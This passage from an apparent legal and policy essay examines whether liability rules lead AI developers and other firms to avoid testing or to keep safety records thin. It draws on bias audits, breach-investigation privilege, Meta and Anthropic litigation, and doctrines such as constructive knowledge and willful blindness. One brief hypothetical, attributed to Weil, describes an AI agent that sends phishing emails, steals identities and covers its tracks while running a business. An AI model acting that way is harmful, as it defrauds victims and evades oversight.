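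Those 17 problems are weak evidence that employers were hiding audits. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that researchers chose all 32 companies because the companies had published audits. The problems concerned things like audit quality and auditor independence. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt write for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

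Interviews with auditors offer better evidence of motive. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people who carried out the audits, prepared companies for them or knew how the city had drafted the law. None described a lawyer telling a client to keep an audit off its website. The auditors did have to negotiate with lawyers over whether the law covered a client's software, which could also keep an audit off the website.

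*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a companion report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, comes closer to showing that firms avoid records for legal reasons. It quotes someone with experience at a software vendor, who said that everybody was scared to publish a ratio below 0.8 because it is "basically grounds for a lawsuit". Auditors told the researchers about clients who had completed an audit and then chosen not to publish it. Other clients were waiting to see whether the city would fine anyone.

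The published results fit that account. Auditors said that many hiring tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. One employer had taken down an earlier report that showed two groups below 0.8 and did not answer when the researchers asked about it. The researchers suggest, based on this pattern, that lawyers may be advising clients that breaking the city's law is safer than publishing, though no lawyer told them so.

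Not every company was deterred. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* compared five published audits. Two, from the insurer The Hartford and the snack maker Frito-Lay, included ratios well under 0.8. Both companies had small applicant pools, and The Hartford's audit contained a warning that such figures "may be volatile or meaningless".

Lawyers and auditors whom Fleischer-Black interviewed said companies were using three arguments to avoid posting an audit. Some companies said that people still made the hiring decisions, some discussed switching the software off for jobs in New York, and others read the duty to publish as a duty to show results only to candidates. A company could hold any of these positions sincerely, or adopt one because it feared what an audit would show.

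*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, reports that the number of public audits had grown to 116 by November 2024, and that they covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Nobody knows what the percentage should be, because the number of Fortune 500 companies that use software covered by the law is unknown.

Most of this evidence concerns employers that may have had a result and kept it private, but a few findings concern information that employers never collected. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about clients that considered data on applicants' sex or ethnicity sensitive, so they held none and concluded that they could not be biased. Another client assumed that half its applicants were women.

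Gaps like these can change the result of an audit. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 men, 36 of the 80 women who stated their sex, and 2 of the 20 women who did not. An audit that leaves out those 20 women will report that the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's, when the true figure is 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often be hiding a breach of the four-fifths rule in this way. But an employer may have an innocent reason for not asking applicants about their ethnicity, and none of the studies shows that employers left the question out to avoid lawsuits.

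### What lawyers tell breach investigators

The clearest evidence of a legal motive comes from cybersecurity. When hackers break into a company's network, the company usually hires a forensic firm to find out how they did it, often through a lawyer in the hope that legal privilege will cover the firm's findings. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in this work, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators.

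Researchers found that lawyers often told forensic firms to leave out recommendations on improving security. Lawyers also limited who inside the company could see the findings, and they increasingly asked for no final report.

Court rulings explain the advice. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a forensic report on a 2019 breach, because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons even if a lawsuit had been unlikely. In 2021 another federal court ordered a law firm, Clark Hill, to produce a report that included advice on tightening its security. Recommendations make a report look like ordinary business advice, which privilege does not protect. A lawyer who has them removed improves the client's chance of keeping the report out of court, but the client's engineers lose the most useful part.

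This is direct testimony from people who gave or received the instructions, and it concerns records that nobody made, the kind of evidence that matters most for the argument about AI developers. However, the interviewees were not a random sample, so the study cannot establish how often lawyers give such instructions. Forensic firms and insurers also have their own reasons to complain about lawyers who take control of an investigation. The interviewees and researchers judge that companies end up less secure, but the study did not compare later breaches at companies with and without a written report. The researchers propose changing privilege rules to remove the incentive.

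A breach investigation also differs from most AI testing because the company already expects a lawsuit when the investigation starts. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer would be an inquiry into why its chatbot had encouraged someone to kill himself. Lawyers may be less involved in a routine test six months before launch, and even if they were involved, a court would be less likely to treat the results as privileged.

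### Advice against "bad documents"

Some companies teach staff to write with future lawsuits in mind. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google, a leading AI developer, had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He wrote that Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". Staff learned to avoid terms such as "market share" and to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. Few findings about motive are this explicit, but the case concerned competition in search, and Mehta made no finding about how Google tests its models.

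General Motors gave similar advice about safety. In 2014 the federal car-safety regulator published GM training slides listing dozens of words that staff should not use in their reports, including "defect" and "deathtrap". GM had recently recalled millions of cars over a faulty ignition switch, which it had taken years to identify. The lawyer Anton Valukas investigated the delay for the company, and several employees told him they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.

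Some of this advice is reasonable. An engineer who calls a rattling glove box a deathtrap could mislead a jury, and asking her to describe the rattle instead makes her report more accurate. But the advice does harm when it leads her to leave out a danger she believes is real.

Lawyers may also recommend keeping two kinds of record. DLA Piper suggests that New York employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their bias audits, to find and fix gaps before they lead to penalties. The firm also encourages employers to keep a clear and organised record of how they comply. An employer that follows both suggestions will have a privileged file on the problems found and an ordinary file on its compliance. Its audits may well improve, but an outsider who asks for its records will probably see only the ordinary file.

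The most serious allegations concern Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram and also trains AI models. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers, and the findings led to congressional hearings and lawsuits. In September 2025 a group of current and former employees gave Congress documents and alleged that, after the leak, Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality.

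Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn said a German teenager told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in Meta's virtual reality. He said a manager then ordered the recording and written notes deleted.

Meta said that the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete data about children under 13 if they collected it without a parent's consent. However, a company can approve many studies and still prevent staff from asking the questions whose answers are most likely to be used against it.

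The following month, Judge Yvonne Williams found that Meta's lawyers had advised its researchers to hold back findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. The District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to young users and had asked for messages between the researchers and the lawyers, which Meta claimed were privileged. Williams ordered Meta to produce some of them under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud.

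Meta replied that these were routine and appropriate discussions between lawyers and their client, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings. A judge can apply the exception without a full trial on whether fraud occurred, so the ruling does not establish that Meta defrauded anyone. The ruling is still unusually strong evidence of motive because the judge based it on the lawyers' own messages.

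Motive is harder to judge in another Meta dispute. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 describe a 2020 study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the work. The plaintiffs say Meta buried evidence that its product caused harm, and Meta says the study's method was flawed. Meta may have stopped the study because the method was flawed, because the result was unwelcome, or for both reasons.

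### What developers stopped publishing about training data

Some of the evidence comes from how AI developers disclose their training data. In February 2023 Meta published a paper on its first LLaMA model that named its data sources and gave the share of each. Books made up 4.5%, and some came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. That July three writers sued Meta for copyright infringement and cited the paper as evidence in their complaint. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The Llama 3 paper in 2024 gave the proportions of broad categories, such as code and mathematics, but did not name the datasets.

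The sequence is weak evidence that lawsuits made Meta more secretive. Meta had probably written most of the Llama 2 paper before the three writers sued, although artists and programmers had already brought copyright cases against other AI companies. OpenAI had also stopped describing its training data by then, citing competition and safety in its March 2023 report on GPT-4.

Meta's internal messages reveal more about its motive than its papers do. In the writers' lawsuit, Meta had to hand over staff discussions about LibGen, a large pirate library, in which employees agreed that the company would not publicly disclose that it had trained on it. One employee warned that press coverage of Meta using a dataset it knew to be pirated could weaken its position with regulators.

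This evidence comes closest to showing an AI developer hiding a training record for something like a legal reason. But hiding a record is very different from not keeping one. Meta's staff wrote down what they were using, why it was risky and what they planned to do about it, and lawyers for the writers who sued Meta read all of it.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows the legal risk that such records can create. Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, a lawful form of copying. He also ruled for Anthropic on the print books it had bought and scanned. But the company had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use.

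The next month Alsup had to decide whether the writers could sue on behalf of others, which required a reliable way to identify the books Anthropic had taken. He allowed a class action over the files from LibGen and another pirate library, PiLiMi, because they came with catalogues that listed titles, authors and identifying numbers. He left out Books3, which Anthropic had also downloaded, because it had no comparable catalogue. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each.

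A developer's lawyer could conclude from this case that poor records reduce legal exposure. Anthropic's exposure was greatest where the records were good, and the worst-documented collection dropped out of the class. Nothing suggests that Anthropic arranged this, since the difference came from how the pirates had organised their files. The case also shows that good records help a company that has behaved lawfully, such as a developer with receipts for the books it bought.

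Developers have generally become less open. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release.

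The researchers had changed both the questions and the list of companies, which accounts for part of the fall. IBM's score shows that a company can be subject to American copyright law and still explain what it trained on. More importantly, the index measures what companies publish, so a developer could score 14 and still have excellent internal records.

### Other reasons for silence

Protecting trade secrets is the obvious alternative explanation for secrecy about training data. A good mix of data is expensive to find and easy to copy, and competition among developers grew sharply in 2023, just as the lawsuits began. Security is another possible reason for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a weapon could help someone else do the same, so a careful developer would limit who can read it.

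These motives better explain why a company would keep a record confidential than why it would not make one. A breach report that stays inside the company reveals nothing to competitors, and the company can restrict access to guard against hackers. The main additional risk in writing the report is that a court may order the company to hand it over. The breach interviews are therefore better evidence of a legal motive than any fall in a transparency score.

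Time pressure is a stronger competing explanation where records are missing altogether. A team with a week to test a model may write little down because it has no time. The rush alleged in *Raine* would be a commercial reason for sparse records. An outsider who sees only those records cannot tell whether haste or legal caution explains the gaps.

Reputation is the hardest motive to separate from legal risk, because the same document can lead to bad press, a regulator's questions and a lawsuit. The Meta employee, for example, worried about press coverage of LibGen because of its possible effect on regulators. Firms may have more than one motive for many of these decisions.

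No published study has shown that a frontier developer (a company that trains the most advanced models) skipped a safety evaluation or left a result unrecorded because it feared liability, and no one has measured how often this happens. Researchers have not interviewed these companies' engineers and lawyers as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who respond to breaches.

The lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the public learned about record-keeping at Google and Meta largely from lawsuits and from employees who had kept copies, and most lawsuits over harm from chatbots are still at an early stage.

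## What a developer is treated as knowing even if it never looked

In a negligence case, courts consider both what a developer knew and what a careful company in its position would have known. Lawyers call the second kind constructive knowledge. Because it counts, a developer cannot defeat a claim merely by proving that nobody at the company knew of a danger. This is the main obstacle in American law to a company that hopes to benefit from not testing.

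Suppose an engineer at the company behind Harris's chatbot discovers in March that it often gets drug questions wrong. The company then has actual knowledge, even if she writes nothing down, because the law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in their work. If nobody tested the chatbot on drug questions but any careful developer would have, the company has only constructive knowledge. Recklessness requires someone to be aware of a serious risk and go ahead anyway.

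Constructive knowledge is normally enough for compensation, but usually not for punitive damages. Suppose a jury would award Harris $300,000 in compensation, plus another $300,000 in punitive damages if the company had actually known. A company that only should have known would pay $300,000 instead of $600,000, so it would still gain from its ignorance.

### The knowledge of an expert

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when he became too ill to work. He and his workmates believed that asbestos dust dissolved in the lungs. He died of asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, before his case against the insulation's makers came to trial.

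In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), makers of asbestos insulation argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. Judge John Minor Wisdom, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. He held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". They must at least keep up with the science on their products, and are presumed to know it. They must also test their products, with more research for more dangerous ones. None of the companies had ever tested how its insulation affected the workers who used it.

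Borel's lawyers could use published research to show what such tests would have found. Dozens of articles on asbestos and health had appeared before 1935, and even an expert witness for the manufacturers agreed that people in the field knew about asbestosis in the 1930s. The decision is therefore stronger authority for treating a company as knowing what outsiders have published than for treating it as knowing what only its own tests could have revealed.

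Borel formally won under strict liability. But because his complaint was about a missing warning, Wisdom asked whether the companies could have foreseen the danger, much as a court would in a negligence case. California's supreme court took a similar approach in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), requiring proof that the danger was known or knowable from the best prevailing science. The *Borel* jury set the damages at $79,436, so failing to test did not protect the companies from paying compensation. But the jury found that none of them had been grossly negligent, and a finding of gross negligence could have exposed them to punitive damages.

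Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects a reasonable AI developer to know the field's common techniques, so ignorance of one would be no excuse. Following industry custom would not be enough if the whole industry were careless. But a developer would not have to adopt research that had not yet become established practice. Choi also suggests that a more lenient standard might suit AI while its methods are changing so quickly. Courts could judge developers as they judge doctors, by what practitioners customarily do. Companies that all skipped the same test would then usually avoid liability, unless the omission was obviously unacceptable.

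Under either standard, a plaintiff's case depends heavily on what somebody has published. Borel could rely on decades of medical journals. If an AI developer keeps its findings about a hazard to itself, a plaintiff will struggle to show that rival developers should have known about the hazard, which can protect them from liability.

### No separate claim for failing to test

Wisdom described the duty to test as "well-established". Yet Bexis (2025), a lawyer who defends makers of drugs and medical devices and writes under that pen name, reports that most states recognise no separate claim for breaching it. Bexis's running list, begun in 2010, contains 151 decisions that reject such a claim. It leaves out decisions that went the other way, such as *Atkinson v. Luitpold*, in which a federal court let a failure-to-test claim proceed under Texas law in 2020.

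A federal court in Minnesota explained the majority view in a 1989 case about a contraceptive device. Companies test products to discover dangers so that they can redesign the product or warn people. If a product is safe and has adequate warnings, the lack of testing hasn't injured anyone.

Plaintiffs can usually get around this by suing over a dangerous design or a missing warning and using the lack of testing as evidence. The highest court in Massachusetts approved that approach in a 1998 breast implant case. Some judges are stricter. In 2023, a federal judge in Georgia excluded evidence about testing from a pelvic mesh case.

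A plaintiff must therefore show what was wrong with the product before the missing test can support the claim. Harris can use his chat log to do this. The companion-chatbot user with depression would find it much harder, and most courts would not compensate her merely because the developer had never studied the question. These are product-liability cases. She might sue for ordinary negligence instead, but she would still have to connect the missing test to her illness.

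### How specific the danger has to be

A company has to test only for dangers it has some reason to suspect, so the outcome of a case can depend on how broadly the court describes the danger. In 2012 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached opposite results in two cases about pumps that delivered anaesthetic into the shoulder joint after surgery. Both patients said the treatment had destroyed their cartilage.

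In *Rodriguez v. Stryker Corp* (2012), Judge Jeffrey Sutton ruled for the manufacturer. The patient relied on 13 articles, according to the product-liability blog Abnormal Use, but the court held that the articles created no duty to warn. A company does not have to test for hidden risks that neither it nor doctors had "a reasonable basis to suspect".

The trial judge in *Krumpelbeck v. Breg Inc* (2012) had reasoned similarly, finding that the danger was unknown "to the entire scientific community", but this time the appeals court reversed. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog explains that the judges accepted that the literature would not have alerted the company to this particular disease. But the literature had linked infusing chemicals into joints to similar harm, and a jury might find that this gave a reasonable manufacturer "notice of the need for testing". One case arose under Tennessee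 law and the other under Ohio law, so the two rulings do not conflict.

AI developers would probably prefer the narrower approach, since nobody can predict the exact words a chatbot will use to mislead a particular user. But according to *Acting with AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior has argued that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even if individual instances are not. Choi likewise thinks that the precise manner of an injury does not matter if the developer should have foreseen its general nature. Companies' own statements may also count against them. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that many AI companies acknowledge that serious misuse is possible, which makes it harder to call such misuse unforeseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that several chief executives have said AI might end the world.

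Such broad warnings may not prove much in a particular case. An executive can fear human extinction without knowing that his chatbot gives bad advice about cold remedies. *Acting with AI* accepts that general foreseeability helps establish a duty of care, but concludes that it does not settle how to divide blame among several parties.

### The European defence

Ignorance is a much weaker defence for a company under European product law. The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive makes a producer strictly liable for harm caused by a defective product. Whatever the producer itself knew, it can escape liability under the development-risk defence only by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

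In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice interpreted the defence as holding producers to the most advanced knowledge, whatever the usual practice in their industry, provided that knowledge was accessible. The court's adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to have read. By the same logic, a safety finding that one AI developer kept to itself might not count against another.

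A developer that skipped a feasible test could not use the defence, because known methods would have revealed the defect. If the evidence leaves it unclear whether anyone could have discovered a danger, a European producer loses because it bears the burden of proof, whereas in a Californian case over a missing warning the injured person bears that burden and would lose.

European courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers dangers that scientists know of but cannot detect. In 1999 a Dutch court allowed it for blood infected with HIV that no test could have detected at the time. Two years later an English judge rejected it for blood infected with hepatitis C, reasoning that doctors had known some donated blood carried the infection, even when they could not tell which. His approach would make the defence harder for chatbot developers to use, because they all know that their models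 sometimes produce false statements.

A new directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It introduces presumptions that help claimants who lack evidence. It also extends the period the defence covers, so a producer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product remained under its control. A developer that can still update its chatbot therefore cannot rely only on what scientists knew at launch.

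### What directors must arrange to hear

Directors have a separate duty to make sure information about serious risks reaches them. They owe it to the company, and shareholders can sue on the company's behalf to enforce it. Many American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, where a judge set out the modern version of the duty in *Caremark* in 1996. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

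Such claims rarely succeeded until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people had died in a listeria outbreak linked to its products. Managers had received reports of contamination, but according to the shareholder who sued, the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for hearing about food safety. He relied on the board's minutes, which showed no regular discussion of it. Delaware's supreme court let the case proceed because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream. It later settled for $60 million.

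In *Marchand*, a gap in the records hurt the defendants because the court inferred from the minutes that the directors had not discussed food safety. An AI developer's board would be wise to hear regular reports on model safety and keep minutes showing that it did.

But directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, so even a mediocre reporting system usually protects them. They do not have to order any particular test, and a committee that hears mainly about the tests a model passed may be enough. Any damages go to the company, so Harris would get nothing.

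### Proving what the missing test would have shown

A few invented figures show how hard it could be for Harris to prove that the missing test would have spared him. Suppose the jury thinks a proper test had an 80% chance of exposing the error. If it had, there was a 75% chance that the company would have fixed the chatbot before launch, and an 80% chance that the fix would have covered his question. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that testing would have prevented his injury is

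80% × 75% × 80% = 48%.

A jury that did the arithmetic would have to find against him.

Some courts have refused to help plaintiffs with the first of those figures. In a 1985 case that Bexis lists, a contraceptive maker had failed to conduct certain studies, and a California appeals court would not presume that they would have shown its pill was to blame. In 2010 a federal judge in California, ruling in another pain-pump case, called the link between a known injury and the unknown result of a hypothetical test "entirely speculative".

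Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, describes a claim against an AI developer that might fail for lack of such proof. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible. They also could not argue that the company should have kept the model off the market. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil writes that current law does not treat refraining from building or deploying a system as a reasonable precaution.

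He would prefer strict liability. A Rhode Island bill he helped design would make the developer pay if the agent's conduct would be a tort had a human done it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts are especially willing to relax the proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. He cites a case in which a ship's captain chose not to try to rescue a sailor lost overboard. The crew had last seen the man more than five hours before noticing he was missing, so a search might well have failed, but a federal appeals court still awarded full damages in 1962.

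Another case he cites, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), more closely resembles a missing safety test. A man and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's supreme court required the motel to prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness, so the motel had deprived the family of evidence as well as protection. A developer that omits a safety test similarly deprives the people its model injures of both.

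Relaxing even one step could change the result for Harris. If the court presumed that the company would have acted on a bad test result, the 75% would drop out of the calculation and his chance would rise to 64%.

Ramakrishnan's reply seems persuasive for a case like Harris's. The woman who sued over the contraceptive could not prove that it had caused her illness, whereas Harris has a transcript of the chatbot's bad advice. He may also be able to run the missing test himself, if the developer has kept the version of the model he used. That would largely settle what the developer would have found, but not what it would have done about it.

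If a company's written release policy promised not to launch any model that failed a certain test, the company might struggle to argue that it would have launched a model regardless of the result. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to keep such promises vague.

Weil's argument is stronger for the phishing agent's victims. They may not know which test the developer should have run, and Ramakrishnan's examples of leniency mostly involve defendants who had neglected an obvious precaution.

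### Three developers

Consider three invented companies, Alder, Brook and Croft. Each sells a chatbot with a dangerous flaw, and each says it did not know.

Alder never tested its chatbot's advice on drug combinations, although all its rivals test theirs. That departure from industry practice would count heavily against it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes standards already emerging for red teaming, risk analysis and outside audits. A court would probably treat Alder as knowing whatever the usual test would have shown. The European defence would also fail, because the test already existed. Alder's best argument would be that its model might have passed. Punitive damages would be harder to win unless Alder skipped the test to avoid learning the result, because the law can treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge.

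Suppose Brook's chatbot gives sensible advice at first but begins to reinforce some users' delusions over months of conversation, and nobody has yet worked out how to test for this. A court that followed *Rodriguez* would probably not treat Brook as knowing about the flaw. But if researchers had reported similar harm in shorter conversations, a jury might decide, as in *Krumpelbeck*, that Brook should have investigated. In Europe, Brook would have to prove that existing science could not have revealed the flaw. This defence would become harder to use if someone published a way to test for it while Brook could still update the chatbot.

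Brook does know that it is selling a product it cannot fully test, and a jury might find the release itself careless. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's supreme court that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Weil expects courts to avoid the question of whether the release was careless. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that negligence law requires only well-established safety practices. If so, Brook has little legal reason to invent the missing test. The test might reveal the flaw and give Brook actual knowledge of it, and once the test became standard, courts would expect Brook to run it on later models.

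Croft does test its chatbot's advice on drugs, but it asks 20 questions where its rivals ask 500. If the chatbot gets one question in 50 dangerously wrong, it has about a 67% chance of completing Croft's test without an error. On the rivals' test it would make ten errors on average, and almost certainly at least one.

Croft has a clean result to show a jury, but that may not make it safer than Alder. *Avoiding product liability claims* describes a federal appeals court decision that held a manufacturer liable for doing no more than a "visible inspection and spot check", and concludes that token testing can leave a company as exposed as no testing. The asbestos manufacturers had also relied on a reassuring result, a 1945 study that found only three cases of asbestosis among shipyard insulation workers. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease generally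 takes at least ten to appear. Judge Wisdom did not accept that the study made the danger unforeseeable.

A court would therefore probably treat Croft as knowing what a 500-question test would have shown. If an engineer had written that 20 questions were too few to catch a rare error, Croft could be worse off than Alder, because her note would show that Croft knew its test was inadequate. Harris might never have learned of her concern if she hadn't written it down.

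## Willful blindness, or deliberate avoidance treated as knowledge

Alder never tested its chatbot's drug advice. If it skipped the test because it suspected what the test would show, an American court could treat it as having known. This doctrine, called willful blindness, adds little to Harris's claim for compensation, which requires only carelessness. It matters where the law requires actual knowledge, as many criminal statutes do, and it can also support a claim for punitive damages.

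### A copied deep fryer

The leading case concerns a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. The French company SEB invented it in the late 1980s and patented it in the United States in 1991. In 1997 a competitor, Sunbeam, asked a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

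SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other retailers to infringe its patent. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), named after Pentalpha's parent company, the U.S. Supreme Court held that such a claim requires knowledge of the infringement. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued. But eight of the nine justices held that willful blindness could take the place of knowledge. A plaintiff has to prove two things:

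1. The defendant subjectively believed there was a high probability that a fact existed.
2. The defendant took deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

"Subjectively" means that the defendant's own belief counts, however unreasonable. A company that should have been suspicious but wasn't may be negligent, but it is not willfully blind. Recklessness is not enough either, because a reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a "known risk" that SEB had a patent. The justices thought this test too weak because it required neither belief in a high probability nor active effort to avoid the truth.

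The Court still ruled against Pentalpha, on circumstantial evidence. The company had researched the market and thought SEB's design worth copying. Its president, John Sham, was an inventor with many American patents. He knew that products made for sale abroad usually carry no American patent markings, yet Pentalpha had copied a fryer made for sale abroad. The Court could think of no reason for not telling the lawyer about the copying except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

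Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in dissent that willful blindness is not knowledge, because a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that avoiding the truth is always as bad as knowing it. For example, a lawyer who knowingly helps a client commit perjury may be more culpable than one who avoids finding out whether the client is lying.

### The compartment in the car

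English courts developed the doctrine in the 19th century. In 1899 the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed a similar idea when it considered a bank officer who "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether a customer has the money to cover a cheque.

The best-known modern version comes from the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). Charles Jewell drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. He told an agent that he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, and had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. Quimbee's *United States v. Jewell*, a summary for law students, also mentions evidence that he knew about the compartment. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him if his ignorance was entirely the result of a "conscious purpose" to avoid the truth.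 The appeals court upheld the conviction. Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented in this case too.

The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, now requires both that the defendant was aware of a high probability that a fact was true and that they deliberately avoided learning the truth. Jurors may not convict someone who actually believed otherwise (for example, that their car contained no drugs), or who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

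In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court applied the criminal doctrine of willful blindness in a civil case. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the Court had never before let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and that the ruling could affect every federal crime that requires knowledge. But the Court also set a strict test that defence lawyers can hold prosecutors to. In *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech*, Savage and McCrary (2012) thought the doctrine had badly needed such limits.

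### Claims that need less than knowledge, and claims that need more

Some statutes make deliberate avoidance easier to prove. The False Claims Act lets the federal government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. The Act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth.

The Supreme Court interpreted that definition in a 2023 case against SuperValu and Safeway, two supermarket chains with pharmacies. Whistle-blowers alleged that the chains had overcharged government health programmes by reporting inflated figures as their "usual and customary" prices. The chains replied that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable company could have read it their way. The justices unanimously held that the test was what the chains themselves had believed. A company is deliberately ignorant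 under the Act if it is aware of a substantial risk that its statement is false and intentionally avoids checking. It acts with reckless disregard if it is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its claim is false but submits it anyway, so the government need not prove that it avoided checking.

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to a federal hospital and certifies that it meets the contract's accuracy requirement. If the developer's managers knew of a serious risk that the chatbot did not meet the requirement, and the requirement mattered to the hospital's decision to pay, the developer could be liable even if it had not deliberately avoided a test. Harris could not use the Act to recover for his own injury, because the Act protects the government's money.

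Copyright law shows how willful blindness can apply to a company that has no duty to look. A safe harbour protects websites that host users' uploads from liability if they meet certain conditions, including promptly removing material they know to be infringing. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York held that willful blindness to specific infringing clips could count as knowledge of them. But the statute says that websites do not have to monitor their services, so YouTube did not have to look for infringing clips. The trial judge later found no willful blindness to specific clips and ruled for YouTube again.

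If courts treated AI evaluations the same way, a developer that ignored a well-founded warning about a specific drug combination might be willfully blind to that danger, but a developer with only a general sense that chatbots make mistakes would not be.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court made knowledge much less important in one kind of copyright case. Record labels had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices of alleged infringement by its customers. Ochoa (2026) reports in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that over two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the labels $1 billion.

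The justices unanimously ruled for Cox. Seven held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement. For decades, lower courts had held providers liable if they knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Since actual knowledge is no longer enough, willful blindness is not enough either.

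*Cox* did not change the patent rule in *Global-Tech*. Hosting sites still have a reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions because, as Ochoa explains, they can face forms of copyright liability that require no intent. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* says the ruling may affect generative AI services. A developer whose users make infringing pictures with its model now has a stronger defence, whether or not it looked into what they were doing. The ruling does not protect a developer that itself copies books to train a model, and it does not directly apply to injuries like Harris's.

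Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, objected that internet providers would now escape liability "regardless of what they know about their users' activity". This is a real drawback, because a provider that isn't liable for what it knows loses a reason to act on it. But keeping records also becomes less risky, so the provider has less reason to avoid them.

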